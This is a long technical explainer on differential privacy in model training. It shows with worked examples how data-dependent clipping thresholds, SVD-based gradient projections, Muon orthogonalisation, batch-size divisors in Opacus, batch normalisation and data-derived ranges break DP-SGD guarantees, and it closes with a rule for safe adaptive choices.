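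The rescaling gets no such reduction. If the observer sees every update, the changes in the sum contribute a divergence of about T · Δ²/(2σ²C²). In the final model, the change has grown to TΔ, but the noise has grown only to √T · σC, so the divergence is

(TΔ)² / (2Tσ²C²) = T · Δ²/(2σ²C²).

The two are equal. If a company trained this way on the 101 updates that gave sums of 560 and 100, the finished model would still reveal whether the client took part.

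*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that no general theorem can guarantee that later training steps obscure the evidence from earlier ones when the loss is non-linear, as it is for neural networks. This holds even for correctly implemented DP-SGD. Annamalai constructs a loss function whose gradients store a running score in the model's parameters. The score measures how strongly the past updates point to one dataset over the other, and each step adds the evidence from the latest update. The final model therefore leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. In his experiments, the measured leakage matched the theoretical limit.

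Nobody would choose that loss for a real task. Annamalai also reviews tests with ordinary losses, most of which found that the final model leaked less than the theory allows, although the difference nearly disappeared when training used no random sampling. The theorems that give a smaller ε for the final model require the loss to meet conditions, such as being linear or strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), that the usual losses for neural networks do not meet. A company therefore cannot assume that keeping the intermediate models secret will make up for the leak through the median.

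### Why a small leak still leaves ε unsupported

A company that raised its reported figure slightly to make it defensible, for example from ε = 8 to 8.5, would have no calculation to justify the extra 0.5. The evenly spread example gives a small number because it assumes that many updates have lengths close to the median and that no single record can shift the median far. Checking whether a particular round meets these assumptions means inspecting the private updates, which brings back the problem with local sensitivity.

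The missing amount also has no useful upper limit. The same median rule gives a slightly weaker guarantee on the evenly spread updates and an ε of at least 53 on the 101 updates at the tipping point. The accountant reports the same figure for both, and that figure must also hold for the 60,000 records.

Geyer and colleagues planned to fix this with a private version of the median, whose privacy loss the accountant can include in its total. Andrew and colleagues later built a rule of this kind, which adjusts the threshold using the fraction of updates that fall below it. They add noise to that fraction because it "may reveal private information" about the size of users' updates.

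## What breaks when gradients are projected with an SVD of private data?

A projection computed from the batch lets one record change which parts of the other records' gradients are kept, whereas a clipping threshold computed from the batch only lets it change their scale. The projection usually leaks more because the noise ends up inside the projected subspace and so cannot hide which subspace was used.

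### Why researchers project gradients

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so for a model with d parameters the noise has a typical length of σC√d. Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, trained a small network with about 130,000 parameters on MNIST. With C = 1 and σ = 4, the noise on one update would have a length of about 1,440, while the sum of 600 clipped gradients would have a length of at most 600.

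The gradients use far fewer directions. Zhou and colleagues found that they stay close to a low-dimensional subspace in both private and ordinary training. *On Differentially Private Subspace Estimation in a Distribution-Free Setting* (Tsfadia, 2024) cites evidence that the dimension of this subspace is sometimes just the number of classes, which is ten for MNIST. Noise in only ten directions would have a length of about 13.

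Projecting before clipping can also preserve more of the useful part of a gradient. *PCDP-SGD* (Sha, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to use this benefit. Suppose a gradient has a useful part of length 1 inside the subspace and a remainder of length 2 outside it. Its total length is 2.24, so clipping it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.45. Projecting first removes the remainder, so the useful part keeps its full length.

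The usual way to find the subspace is a singular value decomposition (SVD). Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of n records, with one column for each of the d parameters. The SVD factors G as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, one for each column of V. Each squared singular value is the sum of the gradients' squared components along its direction. The *top-k subspace* is the span of the first k columns of V. If V now stands for those k columns alone, the projection of a gradient g is VVᵀg. Multiplying by Vᵀ gives k coordinates, and multiplying by V turns them back into a vector with d entries.

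The DP-SGD proof still holds if the projection basis V does not depend on the private data. Projection never lengthens a vector, so adding one record z changes the projected sum by VVᵀclip(g_z), which has length at most C. But the subspace that best fits a batch comes from the SVD of that same batch. Using it makes V differ between neighbouring datasets, so this argument no longer applies.

### One record can swap the subspace

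Suppose C = 1, k = 1, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions. The batch has 50 gradients of length 1 along e₁, 50 of length 1 along e₂, and one of length 0.5 along e₂. The squared singular values are 50 for e₁ and 50.25 for e₂, so the top direction is e₂. The projection removes everything along e₁, leaving a sum of 50.5·e₂.

Now add one record with a gradient of length 1 along e₁. The squared singular value for e₁ rises to 51, and e₁ becomes the top direction. The projected sum is now 51·e₁. The distance between the two sums is

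√(50.5² + 51²) ≈ 72,

where the proof assumed a change of at most 1. The new record accounts for only 1 of the 51 units along e₁. The other 50 come from records that the first projection had deleted, and the second projection deletes all 51 records along e₂.

Clipping has no effect here because no gradient is longer than 1. Suppose the code adds noise with standard deviation 5 to each coordinate of the projected sum. For this pair of datasets, the true ε is about 160, whereas a correct release with the same noise multiplier has ε = 0.9 at the same δ.

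Larger batches make the jump larger. With 5,000 gradients in each direction instead of 50, the projected sum moves by about 7,072.

### The gap between singular values

The direction swaps so easily because the two squared singular values are almost equal. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a result from 1970, limits how far a subspace can turn when its matrix changes slightly. The top-k directions are the leading eigenvectors of GᵀG, and an extra record with clipped gradient g adds ggᵀ to that matrix. The largest eigenvalue of ggᵀ is ‖g‖², which is at most C². Define the gap as s_k² − s_{k+1}². If the gap is larger than C², the largest angle θ between the old and new subspaces satisfies

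sin θ ≤ C² / (gap − C²).

In the example, the gap is 0.25 and C² is 1, so the theorem does not limit how far the subspace can turn, and the subspace turns by 90 degrees.

A batch with 150 gradients of length 1 along e₁ and 49 along e₂ is much more stable. Its gap is 101, so sin θ is at most 0.01. Even so, adding a gradient of length 1 at 34 degrees from e₁ towards e₂ moves the projected sum by about 1.26, close to the 1.25C that the median rule produced on evenly spread updates. If the code added noise to every coordinate after projecting, the loss of privacy would be modest.

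However, the gap depends on the data. Some possible datasets have no gap, so the theorem gives no bound that covers every pair of neighbours. An analyst who measures the gap in her own gradients and sets the noise accordingly is again using local sensitivity.

Researchers do assume a gap when they prove a method's accuracy. Sha and colleagues take their subspace from public data and show that its error grows as the gap shrinks. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (2023) gives a similar result for a privately computed subspace. If the gap is small, these methods produce a worse model but don't expose anyone's record.

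### The output reveals the subspace

The figure of 160 is for noise added to every coordinate, which gives up the main benefit of projecting. To keep that benefit, the noise must stay in k directions, so the code can either add it to the k projected coordinates or add it to all d coordinates and then project. Either way, the output lies inside the subspace, and anyone who sees it learns something about V.

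In the e₁ and e₂ example, the output always lies on the e₂ axis without the extra record and on the e₁ axis with it. The axes meet only at zero, where continuous noise lands with probability 0. The output therefore falls on the e₂ axis with probability 1 without the record and 0 with it, so δ must be 1, as in the median example. Raising σ from 5 to 5,000 does not help, because the noise only moves the output along its axis.

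The same argument applies to any two different subspaces of dimension k, however small the angle between them. They overlap in a space of lower dimension, and Gaussian noise that fills one of them lands in the overlap with probability 0. In the stable example with a gap of 101, the new record turns the top direction by about a quarter of a degree. Before noise, this puts the projected sum about 0.69 away from the e₁ axis, far more than the rounding errors of about 0.00001 that standard 32-bit arithmetic produces for numbers of this size. The adversary in the definition has both datasets, so she can compute both subspaces and check which one contains the output.

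The leak also doesn't depend on an unusual record. When the gap is positive, an added gradient leaves the top-k subspace unchanged only if it lies entirely inside the subspace or is perpendicular to it. Real gradients almost always have components both inside and outside it. The threshold leak was small on ordinary data, but the SVD leak exposes nearly every record whose batch the adversary knows.

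Random sampling only lowers the δ needed for a single step to about the sampling rate. The adversary does not know which records are in the batch, but only a finite number of batches leave out a given record. Unless one of them happens to produce the same subspace as the actual batch, an output computed with the record lies outside all of their subspaces with probability 1. At a sampling rate of 0.01, the required δ is 1,000 times the usual 10⁻⁵, and over 10,000 steps the record enters about 100 batches. A real attacker could not search through every possible batch of 600 records, but differential privacy must hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

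Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) prove a closely related result in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*. When a server sees only the sum of users' updates, the randomness of sampling cannot protect users if changing one record introduces a gradient outside the span of all the original ones. The guarantee then fails for every δ up to the probability that training uses the record. In their example, the last quarter of the entries is zero in three users' updates and non-zero in the fourth user's. The other users add no randomness to those entries, so a change in the fourth user's data is visible there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any change caused by one record must stay inside the subspace that contains the randomness. A projection computed from raw gradients breaks this condition even with added noise.

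Keeping the intermediate models secret does not always help. Suppose the code computes V once, from the gradients of the full dataset at a publicly known starting point, and uses it throughout training. Every update lies in the same subspace, and so does the difference between the final model and the starting point, so anyone with the final model can run the test. If the code recomputes V often, the final model combines updates from many subspaces, and the exact argument applies only to the individual updates.

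An attack on a related mechanism shows how well such a test can work in practice. LoRA adapts a large model by training small matrices alongside its frozen weights. *LoRA and Privacy* (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026) studied whether LoRA's random starting matrices could protect privacy without added noise. In some versions, each update is a gradient matrix multiplied by a random low-rank matrix. The paper proves that two neighbouring datasets can give outputs that do not overlap, so no finite ε holds for any δ below 1. In 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10, its attack scored above 0.99 at telling whether training had included a planted record, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

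Hu and colleagues' random matrix does not depend on the data, so adding Gaussian noise can fix their mechanism. The noise makes the outputs overlap, which lets them prove a guarantee. If V is computed from the private gradients and the noise stays inside its span, the outputs still do not overlap.

### Adding noise before the projection

The noisy sum is already private, so projecting it is post-processing with no further privacy loss if the projection comes from public data. Zhou and colleagues make this argument for their method, which computes VVᵀ(g + b), where g is the batch gradient, b is Gaussian noise, and V comes from public data. If V comes from the private batch, the argument fails because the projection uses the private data a second time, even though the formula looks the same. In the e₁ and e₂ example, the code would add noise to both coordinates and then use the raw gradients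 to determine which one to set to exactly zero.

When V comes from public data, the timing of the projection hardly matters for privacy. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision*, clip each gradient, project it and then add noise. Sha and colleagues project before clipping. Both methods are safe because the subspace is the same for neighbouring private datasets.

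If only private data is available, the code can add noise to the full gradient first and take the SVD of the result. Every later step, including the choice of V, is then post-processing, so the accountant's ε remains correct. However, the noise hides the structure that the SVD is supposed to find.

*Sample-Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning via Gradient Matrix Denoising* (2025) plots the singular values of the gradient for one layer of a language model, before and after noise is added. Below a certain threshold, the signal is indistinguishable from noise. For an m × n matrix whose entries have noise of standard deviation s, random matrix theory puts this threshold at about s·(mn)^(1/4). With s = 2 and a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 parameters, it is about 63. A batch of 60 gradients, each clipped to length 1, could not reach it even if all 60 were identical, but larger batches can. The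 paper proposes a way to denoise the matrix when some singular values stand out from the noise, and this is also post-processing.

In federated learning, it also matters whether clients add noise separately or jointly. *Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026) describes an earlier method in which each client adds noise to its own matrix, takes a truncated SVD and sends the result to a server for merging. This is safe, but each client has to add enough noise to protect its data without relying on the noise from other clients. The 2026 method instead splits the noise among the N clients so that it adds up to the noise of one central release. Each client needs to add only 1/N of the total variance, and the trade-off between privacy and accuracy does not depend on the number of clients.

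### Compression and whitening

Gradient compression can contain the same mistake. A truncated SVD replaces a matrix with its best rank-r approximation, which keeps only the r largest singular values. Suppose the summed gradient of a layer is a 2 × 2 matrix with 50 and 50.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank-one approximation keeps only the 50.5. If another record adds 1 to the first entry, the approximation keeps the 51 and drops the 50.5, so the compressed gradient again moves by about 72.

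Compressing each record's gradient separately avoids this problem if the code clips afterwards. No other record affects that record's compressed gradient, so one record still changes the sum by at most C. It is also safe to compress after adding the noise. In *FedSVD* (2025), a server uses an SVD to refactor LoRA matrices after the clients have trained them with DP-SGD, so the SVD does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

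Whitening divides the gradients' component along each singular direction by the corresponding singular value, so that the gradients vary equally in every direction. If the singular values come from the batch itself, each record's whitened gradient has length at most 1, and a programmer might conclude that the sum has sensitivity 1.

Suppose 100 records have gradients of length 0.01 along some direction, and no other record has any component there. The singular value is 0.1, and whitening divides by it, so each record contributes 0.1 and the total is 10. Now add one record with a gradient of length 1 in that direction. The singular value rises to about 1.005, the 100 old contributions shrink to a combined 0.995, and the new record adds another 0.995. The total drops by about 8, to 1.99. If the code adds noise first and then whitens with the raw singular values, the new record also shrinks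 the noise in that direction tenfold, which reveals the record just as a batch-computed threshold does.

### Memory-saving training with GaLore

GaLore is a training method that saves memory by projecting gradients. For each layer, it takes the SVD of an earlier gradient and projects later gradients onto the top r singular directions. Adam, the optimiser most often used for large models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, which is 2 million numbers for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer. GaLore keeps these averages for the projected gradients instead, so with r = 10 it stores 20,000 numbers, plus 10,000 for the projection itself.

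GaLore can look safer than it is because it uses an earlier gradient. Adaptive composition covers only choices based on earlier *private outputs*, and a gradient without noise is not a private output, even if it comes from an earlier step.

In *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) state that a private GaLore must clip the gradients and add noise before the SVD. They built this version, and it performed much worse than a private version of Adam at training image models from scratch. The noise had flattened the singular values, leaving little structure for the SVD to find. They switched to random projections, which do not depend on the data and can therefore come before the noise.

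In *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) say the top singular vectors of the current gradient are ideal for accuracy, but warn that using them "violates the differential privacy". They instead take the directions from the model's past updates, which already contain noise. The 2025 survey *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* describes two other projection methods that use public data.

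No published private training method appears to project with an SVD of raw private gradients while claiming the ordinary DP-SGD guarantee, so the case against doing so rests on the derivation and on warnings like these. The risk is greater when a programmer adds clipping and noise to existing GaLore code without moving its SVD.

### Orthogonalising optimisers such as Muon

Muon is a recent optimiser that keeps a running average of each layer's gradients, called the momentum. It replaces the momentum matrix, whose SVD is UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. Muon approximates this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication known as Newton–Schulz iteration. A reviewer who searches the code for an SVD will not find one, although the step depends on the singular vectors as it would with an explicit SVD.

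Orthogonalising a raw gradient can turn a small change into a large one. For example, if a layer's summed gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 50 and 0.5, Muon's orthogonalisation step turns both entries into 1. Adding a record whose gradient is −1 in the second diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere changes the 0.5 to −0.5, which orthogonalisation turns into −1. The record's gradient has length 1, but adding it changes the output by 2.

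Unlike a projected sum, this output has a worst-case limit that looks useful, but noise scaled to that limit would overwhelm the output of a large layer. A matrix with r singular values equal to 1 has length √r, so no record can change it by more than 2√r. Scaling the noise to this bound would give a valid guarantee. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, though, the output has a total length of 32, and noise on a scale of about 63 would be added to each of its million entries.

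The practical solution is to add the noise first. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, clip each gradient and add noise exactly as DP-SGD does, then compute the momentum and orthogonalise it. Kim and Fan (2026), in *DP-Muon*, independently use the same order. The momentum and orthogonalisation steps are then post-processing, so both methods have the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD. Kim and Fan's theorem requires all access to the training data to go through the noisy gradient. It would not apply if an implementation also used the raw gradients to choose a scaling factor for the orthogonalisation.

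Noise still affects the quality of the step. Orthogonalising is non-linear, so its average output for a noisy matrix differs from its output for the noiseless matrix, even though the noise averages to zero. Kim and Fan reduce this bias by adding more noise to the matrix, measuring how the output shifts and correcting for it. The correction uses only the noisy gradients, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, however many times they repeat the measurement.

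Adding noise first has worked better for Muon than for GaLore. On CIFAR-10, Gaponov and colleagues' method had the lowest average test loss at all but one batch size, although at intermediate sizes its lead was within the variation between runs. On a language model with 30 million parameters, it did best with small batches, while private Adam did best near the optimal batch size for private training.

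## Which other routine steps make the same mistake?

Adding noise first does not protect a later step that uses a number taken from the private data. The most common example is dividing the noisy sum by a batch size to get an average, as most DP-SGD code does. If the programmer fixed the batch size in advance, this division is post-processing. But many programs divide by the number of records sampled into the batch, or by a number calculated from the private dataset's size, and one extra record can change either number.

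*How Private are DP-SGD implementations?* notes that rescaling by the batch size is common, and treats the divisor as part of the learning rate. This works when the divisor is constant, but Wang and colleagues argue that many published methods rely on the same reasoning when theirs is not.

### Three versions of one update

They compare three versions of a training step, where N is the size of the dataset, q is the sampling rate and |B| is the number of records in the sampled batch:

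1. the plain noisy sum, sum + Z
2. the expected-size average, (sum + Z)/(Nq)
3. the batch-size average, (sum + Z)/|B|

The usual privacy proof covers only the gradient sum, not its division by the expected batch size, Nq. Under add/remove privacy, an extra record changes this divisor to (N + 1)q, so the noise in the average shrinks by a fraction of about 1/N. The dη² rule derived for clipping thresholds then gives an average privacy loss of about d/N² per step for a model with d parameters. Sampling does not reduce this loss, because N changes whether or not the record enters the batch.

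Wang and colleagues prove that the leak grows with the number of parameters, d. As d increases, their guarantee for the expected-size average weakens towards no protection, while the guarantee for the plain sum does not depend on d. In some of their cases, the claimed guarantee implies that an adversary who misses the record half the time must have a false positive rate above 40%, but the corrected guarantee allows a rate below 20%.

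These figures are limits on what can be proved. The real leak may be smaller, because the analysis assumes the adversary has extra information about which records are in each batch. Wang and colleagues therefore call the shortfall a "potential" violation unless q = 1, when every record is in every batch and the adversary gains no extra information.

A simple dataset shows that a real violation can occur at any sampling rate. Suppose every training image is blank and the network has no constant terms, so each image produces zeros in every layer and a gradient of zero. Each update is then pure noise divided by Nq, and knowing the batch would not help the adversary. Adding another blank image leaves the sum of the gradients unchanged but increases N, which reduces the noise in the average.

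The accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the earlier 10,000-step run. If that run uses 60,000 blank images and a model with 1,485,217 parameters, the size of one that Wang and colleagues studied, the average privacy loss over the run is about 4.1 and the true ε is about 16. For their smaller model, with 26,010 parameters, the true ε is about 1.5.

### Dividing by the actual batch size

The extra record changes the batch-size average only when it enters the batch, and it then affects both the noise and the signal. Suppose C = 1 and a batch has 99 gradients of length 1 in the same direction, so their average has length 1. Adding a gradient of length 1 in the opposite direction reduces that length to 98/100 = 0.98, a change of 0.02. In general, adding one record can move an average of m clipped gradients by up to 2C/(m + 1).

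*Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025), which fine-tunes models on private image–text pairs, says that the sensitivity of the average is "commonly taken as" C/m under add/remove adjacency. That is correct if m is a constant, but if m is the actual number of records, the sensitivity is almost twice as high.

The noise also reveals the batch size. With a million parameters, an observer can usually tell a batch of 600 from one of 601. But random sampling makes the batch size vary by about 24 in either direction, so the observer learns little from the exact size about whether a particular record is present. At low sampling rates, the main effect is the factor of two that van Dijk and Nguyen attribute to revealing the batch size.

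Higher sampling rates remove this protection. At q = 1, the batch is the whole dataset, so the two averages are identical. Wang and colleagues accordingly find that the batch-size average leaks more as q rises, but at q = 0.7 on the full 60,000 MNIST images, their limit for this version stays close to the claimed guarantee.

### Audits of four methods

Wang and colleagues then tested the code of four published methods. DPSGD-HF trains image classifiers on handcrafted features, DPSUR keeps only selected updates, and PrivImage and DP-FETA generate synthetic images. For each setting, they ran a single training step 10,000 times and tried to identify which of two neighbouring datasets had produced each output. Their test rescales each output twice, once as each dataset would require, and checks which version looks like standard normal noise.

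All four methods leaked more than the claimed guarantee allows. On synthetic data, the leak grew with the number of outputs, and the gap was much larger at about 100 outputs or more.

Three of the methods use Opacus, but in versions that don't match their papers. The papers describe dividing by the expected batch size, whereas DPSGD-HF's code uses a version that divides by the actual batch size, and the other two use one that rounds the expected size down. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with version 0.15.0, which follows the papers' description. They tested the original code only for DPSUR.

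The datasets were also tiny, one with four records and the other with five. At that size the noise changes by a quarter, which gives an average privacy loss of about 0.058 per parameter, or more than 1,100 for a model with 20,000 parameters. Any reasonable test would detect a loss that large. The audits confirm that the leak exists in running code, but they do not measure it at realistic sizes. Wang and colleagues say that larger audits would take too much computing time.

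### Does the Opacus leak matter only for small datasets?

Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues (2021) designed Opacus so that programmers can make training private by adding as little as two lines of code. The programmer may therefore never see the divisor. Under the default setting, Opacus averages the gradients. According to Wang and colleagues, versions 0.12 and 0.13 did this by dividing by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 and 0.15 by Nq, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 by Nq rounded down to a whole number.

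Cebere and colleagues' testing tool flagged the problem in Opacus. They describe it as a violation for small datasets and note that the privacy loss falls as the dataset grows. A bug report had raised a similar issue more than two years earlier, and the developers had not fixed it. Wang and colleagues recount that the earlier test measured an ε of about 2.5 where the accountant gave 1.2, but that the accounting was accurate on large datasets. The earlier test used outputs with few dimensions.

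The d/N² rule explains why both sides are partly right. Over T steps the average loss is about Td/N², so the leak becomes serious once N is smaller than about √(Td). For 10,000 steps, this threshold is about 16,000 records for the model with 26,010 parameters and about 122,000 for the model with 1,485,217. For a model with a billion parameters it is more than 3 million, so the leak can be serious even in a dataset that is quite large by ordinary standards.

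This assumes that the adversary sees every update. As with the noise from a batch-computed threshold, the final model alone leaks no more than a single step does. In the blank-image example, that limit is d/N², or only 0.0004 for the larger model and 60,000 records. The leak is much less worrying for a company that publishes only the finished model than for a federated system that sends out every update.

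Rounding makes the leak rarer but larger. At q = 0.005, the rounded divisor increases by one for every 200 records added. For the other 199 additions it stays the same and the division leaks nothing, so an audit that tests one large dataset will probably miss the leak. When the divisor increases, the noise changes by a fraction of about 1/(Nq), compared with 1/N without rounding, so the average privacy loss is 1/q² = 40,000 times as large.

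Wang and colleagues examine such a jump in an appendix. Adding one record to a dataset of 140,199 raises Nq from 700.995 to 701, so the divisor, which is rounded down, goes from 700 to 701. They calculate a limit on the guarantee for 200 steps with σ = 10 and find that the guarantee can be weaker than the one Opacus's accountant computes. The dη² rule gives the following average losses for the same run.

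| Parameters | Exact Nq | Nq rounded down |
|---|---:|---:|
| 26,010 | 0.0003 | 10.6 |
| 1,485,217 | 0.015 | 606 |

The ordinary noisy sum would have an average loss of about 0.00003 in this run. Even the exact divisor gives a higher loss, but for the smaller model the amount is negligible in practice. The rounded divisor leaves almost no protection against an adversary who sees every update, even though the dataset has 140,000 records.

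### Fixing the divisor

The simplest fix is to divide by a constant, such as 700, regardless of the dataset's actual size. The constant does not need to be exact, because one that is 5% too high has the same effect on an ordinary gradient step as a 5% lower learning rate. Opacus 1.5.4 also has a setting that leaves the sum undivided, so the programmer can build a fixed divisor into the learning rate.

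The sampling rate needs the same care. Cebere and colleagues found that Opacus also calculates it from the length of the dataset. If a program fixes the expected batch size at m and sets the sampling rate to q = m/N, where N is the number of records, the divisor is constant but an extra record slightly lowers every other record's chance of selection. Together, these changes can shift the expected sum by about as much as the new record's own expected contribution.

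Cebere and colleagues recommend that the user supply the dataset size explicitly, or release it privately if it is not public. A private release can be accurate and add little privacy loss. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 100 would typically change a count of 60,000 by less than 0.2%, with an average privacy loss of 0.00005.

Replace-one privacy avoids the problem because neighbouring datasets have the same size, so Nq is the same for both and may be public, but the noise has to cover a change of 2C. A third definition, zero-out adjacency, avoids this doubling by comparing a dataset with one in which a record's gradient is set to zero but its place remains. Pillutla and colleagues explain that this allows publishing the dataset size while keeping a meaning close to add/remove. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) also analyses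 DP-SGD under this definition, with a sensitivity of C, to get the tightest possible worst-case guarantees.

Neither the replace-one nor the zero-out definition protects the dataset size. Many organisations publish that number anyway, and for them a guarantee under either definition accurately describes what the code protects.

### Clipping the batch average

A programmer who converts ordinary training code to private training may keep a line that clips the batch's average gradient and add noise after it. Suppose C = 1 and a batch has 599 gradients of length 1 in the same direction. Their sum divided by a fixed 600 gives an average of 0.998. Adding a record with a gradient of length 60,000 in the opposite direction changes the average to −99, which is clipped to −1, so one record moves the result by almost 2C. If the programmer assumed that each record could contribute at most C/600, the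 noise is about 1,200 times too small.

Clipping the average is valid if the noise is scaled to a sensitivity of 2C. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues prove this under replace-one privacy in *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). Whatever happens inside the batch, the clipped average has length at most C, so replacing a record can at worst reverse its direction, which changes it by at most 2C.

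The guarantee is the same as with individual clipping, but the signal is much weaker. With the same noise, 600 individually clipped gradients can add up to a length of 600C, while the clipped average never exceeds C. Nguyen and colleagues used the method to train a standard image network that did not converge on CIFAR-10 with individual clipping. They acknowledge that their experiments added little noise and so gave only weak privacy.

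In *DataGuard*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) use the same bounds in a hardware design that lets gradients leave a device only after they have been clipped and had noise added. They scale the noise to 2C when clipping a batch and to C when clipping each example. They note that clipping a batch hides whether a client took part in federated learning, while clipping each example hides whether a particular record was in the training data. In the first case the client is the record, so clipping its whole update is per-record clipping.

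### Batch normalisation and contrastive losses

Nguyen and colleagues used batch clipping because their network included batch normalisation. This common type of layer subtracts the batch's mean from each value inside the network and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation, so each record's gradient depends on the other records in the batch.

For example, suppose a layer receives the value −1 from 50 records and +1 from another 50. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization leaves the values unchanged. Adding one record with a value of 1,000 raises the mean to 9.9 and the standard deviation to 99. The two groups now have almost identical values, −0.11 and −0.09. The second group has also changed sign, which can reverse the gradients for the next layer's weights.

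A reply in the Opacus forum thread *Why BatchNorm layer is not compatible with DP-SGD* explains that, with batch normalization, clipping each gradient separately does not restore the bound. Another thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, suggests a sensitivity of C times the batch size, but calls this a gross overestimate that would lead to a "ridiculously high" privacy budget. A safe worst-case bound is twice that sensitivity, because every clipped gradient could reverse direction. Noise on that scale would hide the signal as much as it does with batch clipping.

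Batch normalisation can also leak information through the running averages of means and variances that it keeps for use after training. These averages become part of the published model, but DP-SGD adds noise only to the gradients.

The usual solution is to normalise each record separately. For images, a layer can calculate the mean and standard deviation over each image's pixels. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) instead feeds a fixed set of public data points into the network alongside the private data, during both training and testing. The gradients stay independent if the layer normalises each private record using only that record and the public points.

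A contrastive loss creates the same dependence without any special layer. It trains a model to give matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, similar internal representations, and to push apart items that do not match. The non-matching items usually come from the same batch. For record i, a typical loss is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity score between photograph i and caption j. The sum includes every caption in the batch, so changing one caption changes the gradient for every photograph.

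Adding one caption can greatly change every photograph's gradient. If all the scores in a batch of 100 are equal, each caption has 1% of the weight in the sum. A new caption that scores 10 points higher with every photograph takes 99.5% of the weight, and each photograph's gradient then mainly pushes the photograph away from that caption. Because one caption can change all the gradients at once, clipping each photograph's gradient does not limit the combined change to C. The programmer can take the non-matching items from public data, or treat the whole batch as one unit and accept the drawbacks of batch clipping.

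### Ranges and label sets read from the data

The mistake can also happen before training starts. Suppose a programmer scales incomes to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by the largest income in the dataset. If the largest is $200,000 and someone with an income of $1 billion joins, everyone else's scaled income falls to at most 0.0002. Their gradients then change at every step, and the privacy proof no longer applies.

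Cebere and colleagues found a similar problem in dpmm, a library for generating synthetic tables. If the user does not specify the possible values of each column, the library sets the range by adding one to the largest value in the private data. In a table of hospital patients' ages, a single 104-year-old would extend the range beyond every other patient's age, which could reveal that someone that old is in the data.

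They also found that the logistic regression classifier in IBM's Diffprivlib library reads its list of classes from the private labels. If only one patient has a rare diagnosis, removing that patient removes the diagnosis from the list. Anyone who sees the list can then tell with certainty which of the two datasets was used, so δ must be 1. Unlike the leak from the Opacus divisor, this one can be exploited without access to the training updates and does not shrink as the dataset grows.

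Even the decision to run a private calculation can reveal a record. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine calculates private quantiles of sequence lengths only if at least one sequence has a length other than one. Cebere and colleagues point out that an observer who sees whether this calculation ran can infer whether such a sequence exists.

A programmer can avoid these leaks by using public limits, such as ages from 0 to 120 or a standard list of diagnoses, and including every possible value whether or not it appears in the data. The program can clip numbers outside the range and put unlisted categories under "other". If no suitable public limits exist, the program has to estimate them with a differentially private mechanism and count its privacy loss.

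## Which adaptive choices are safe, and why does the accountant not flag the others?

A privacy accountant does not receive the clipping threshold, so it gives the same ε whether the code clips at a constant or at the raw median of each batch. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces ordinary clipping with a different formula and proves that any accountant valid for DP-SGD is also valid for the new method, because one record still changes the sum by at most C. A new clipping formula that keeps this bound does not need a new accountant, but its designer has to prove the bound because the accountant does not check it.

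Extra checks during training would not help much, because sensitivity compares two datasets and a training run uses only one. For example, a programmer could stop the run if any clipped gradient is longer than C, but under the median rule this check always passes because the code clips every gradient to the current median.

Training also looks normal, and accuracy may even rise. In experiments by Bu and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network reached 45% accuracy with the best threshold, 31% with twice that value and 0.1% with four times. A rule that uses the private gradients to find a good threshold can therefore look like a real improvement.

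Reproducing the results may not expose the fault either. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 techniques for private image classification. They matched the reported results for all 11, but only seven kept their full advantage on new datasets or models. These results concern test accuracy. The paper also includes some empirical privacy measurements, but its ten-item checklist for future work has no item on whether the sensitivity bound holds, so a method with an invalid proof could satisfy all ten.

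### The rule

A quantity used in a training step, such as a threshold, a projection or a divisor, may depend on:

1. constants or public data
2. outputs that the training has already released with noise
3. the single record being processed
4. a separate noisy measurement of the private data, if the accountant includes its privacy loss.

An adaptive choice must not depend on the raw values of other records, whether from the current batch or an earlier one. The number of records is also a raw value under add/remove privacy, so the Opacus divisor breaks this rule. The code must still limit each record's contribution to C and scale the noise to C.

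The proof compares two neighbouring datasets after the same released outputs, with the same shared records in the batch.

- **Constants and public data** are identical for both datasets, so the proof for a fixed threshold or projection applies.
- **Earlier noisy outputs** are also identical in this comparison. Adaptive composition allows the comparison because the accountant has already counted what those outputs reveal.
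- **A record's own gradient** affects only that record's contribution, so the shared records' contributions still cancel.
- **A separate noisy measurement** becomes one more released output, so the previous argument applies once the accountant has added its loss. A noisy count of the gradients below the current threshold is one example.

Many adaptive methods satisfy the first condition. Among those that Bao and Bindschaedler survey, one lowers the threshold steadily to half its starting value, and another sets it to the 90th percentile of gradient lengths on public data.

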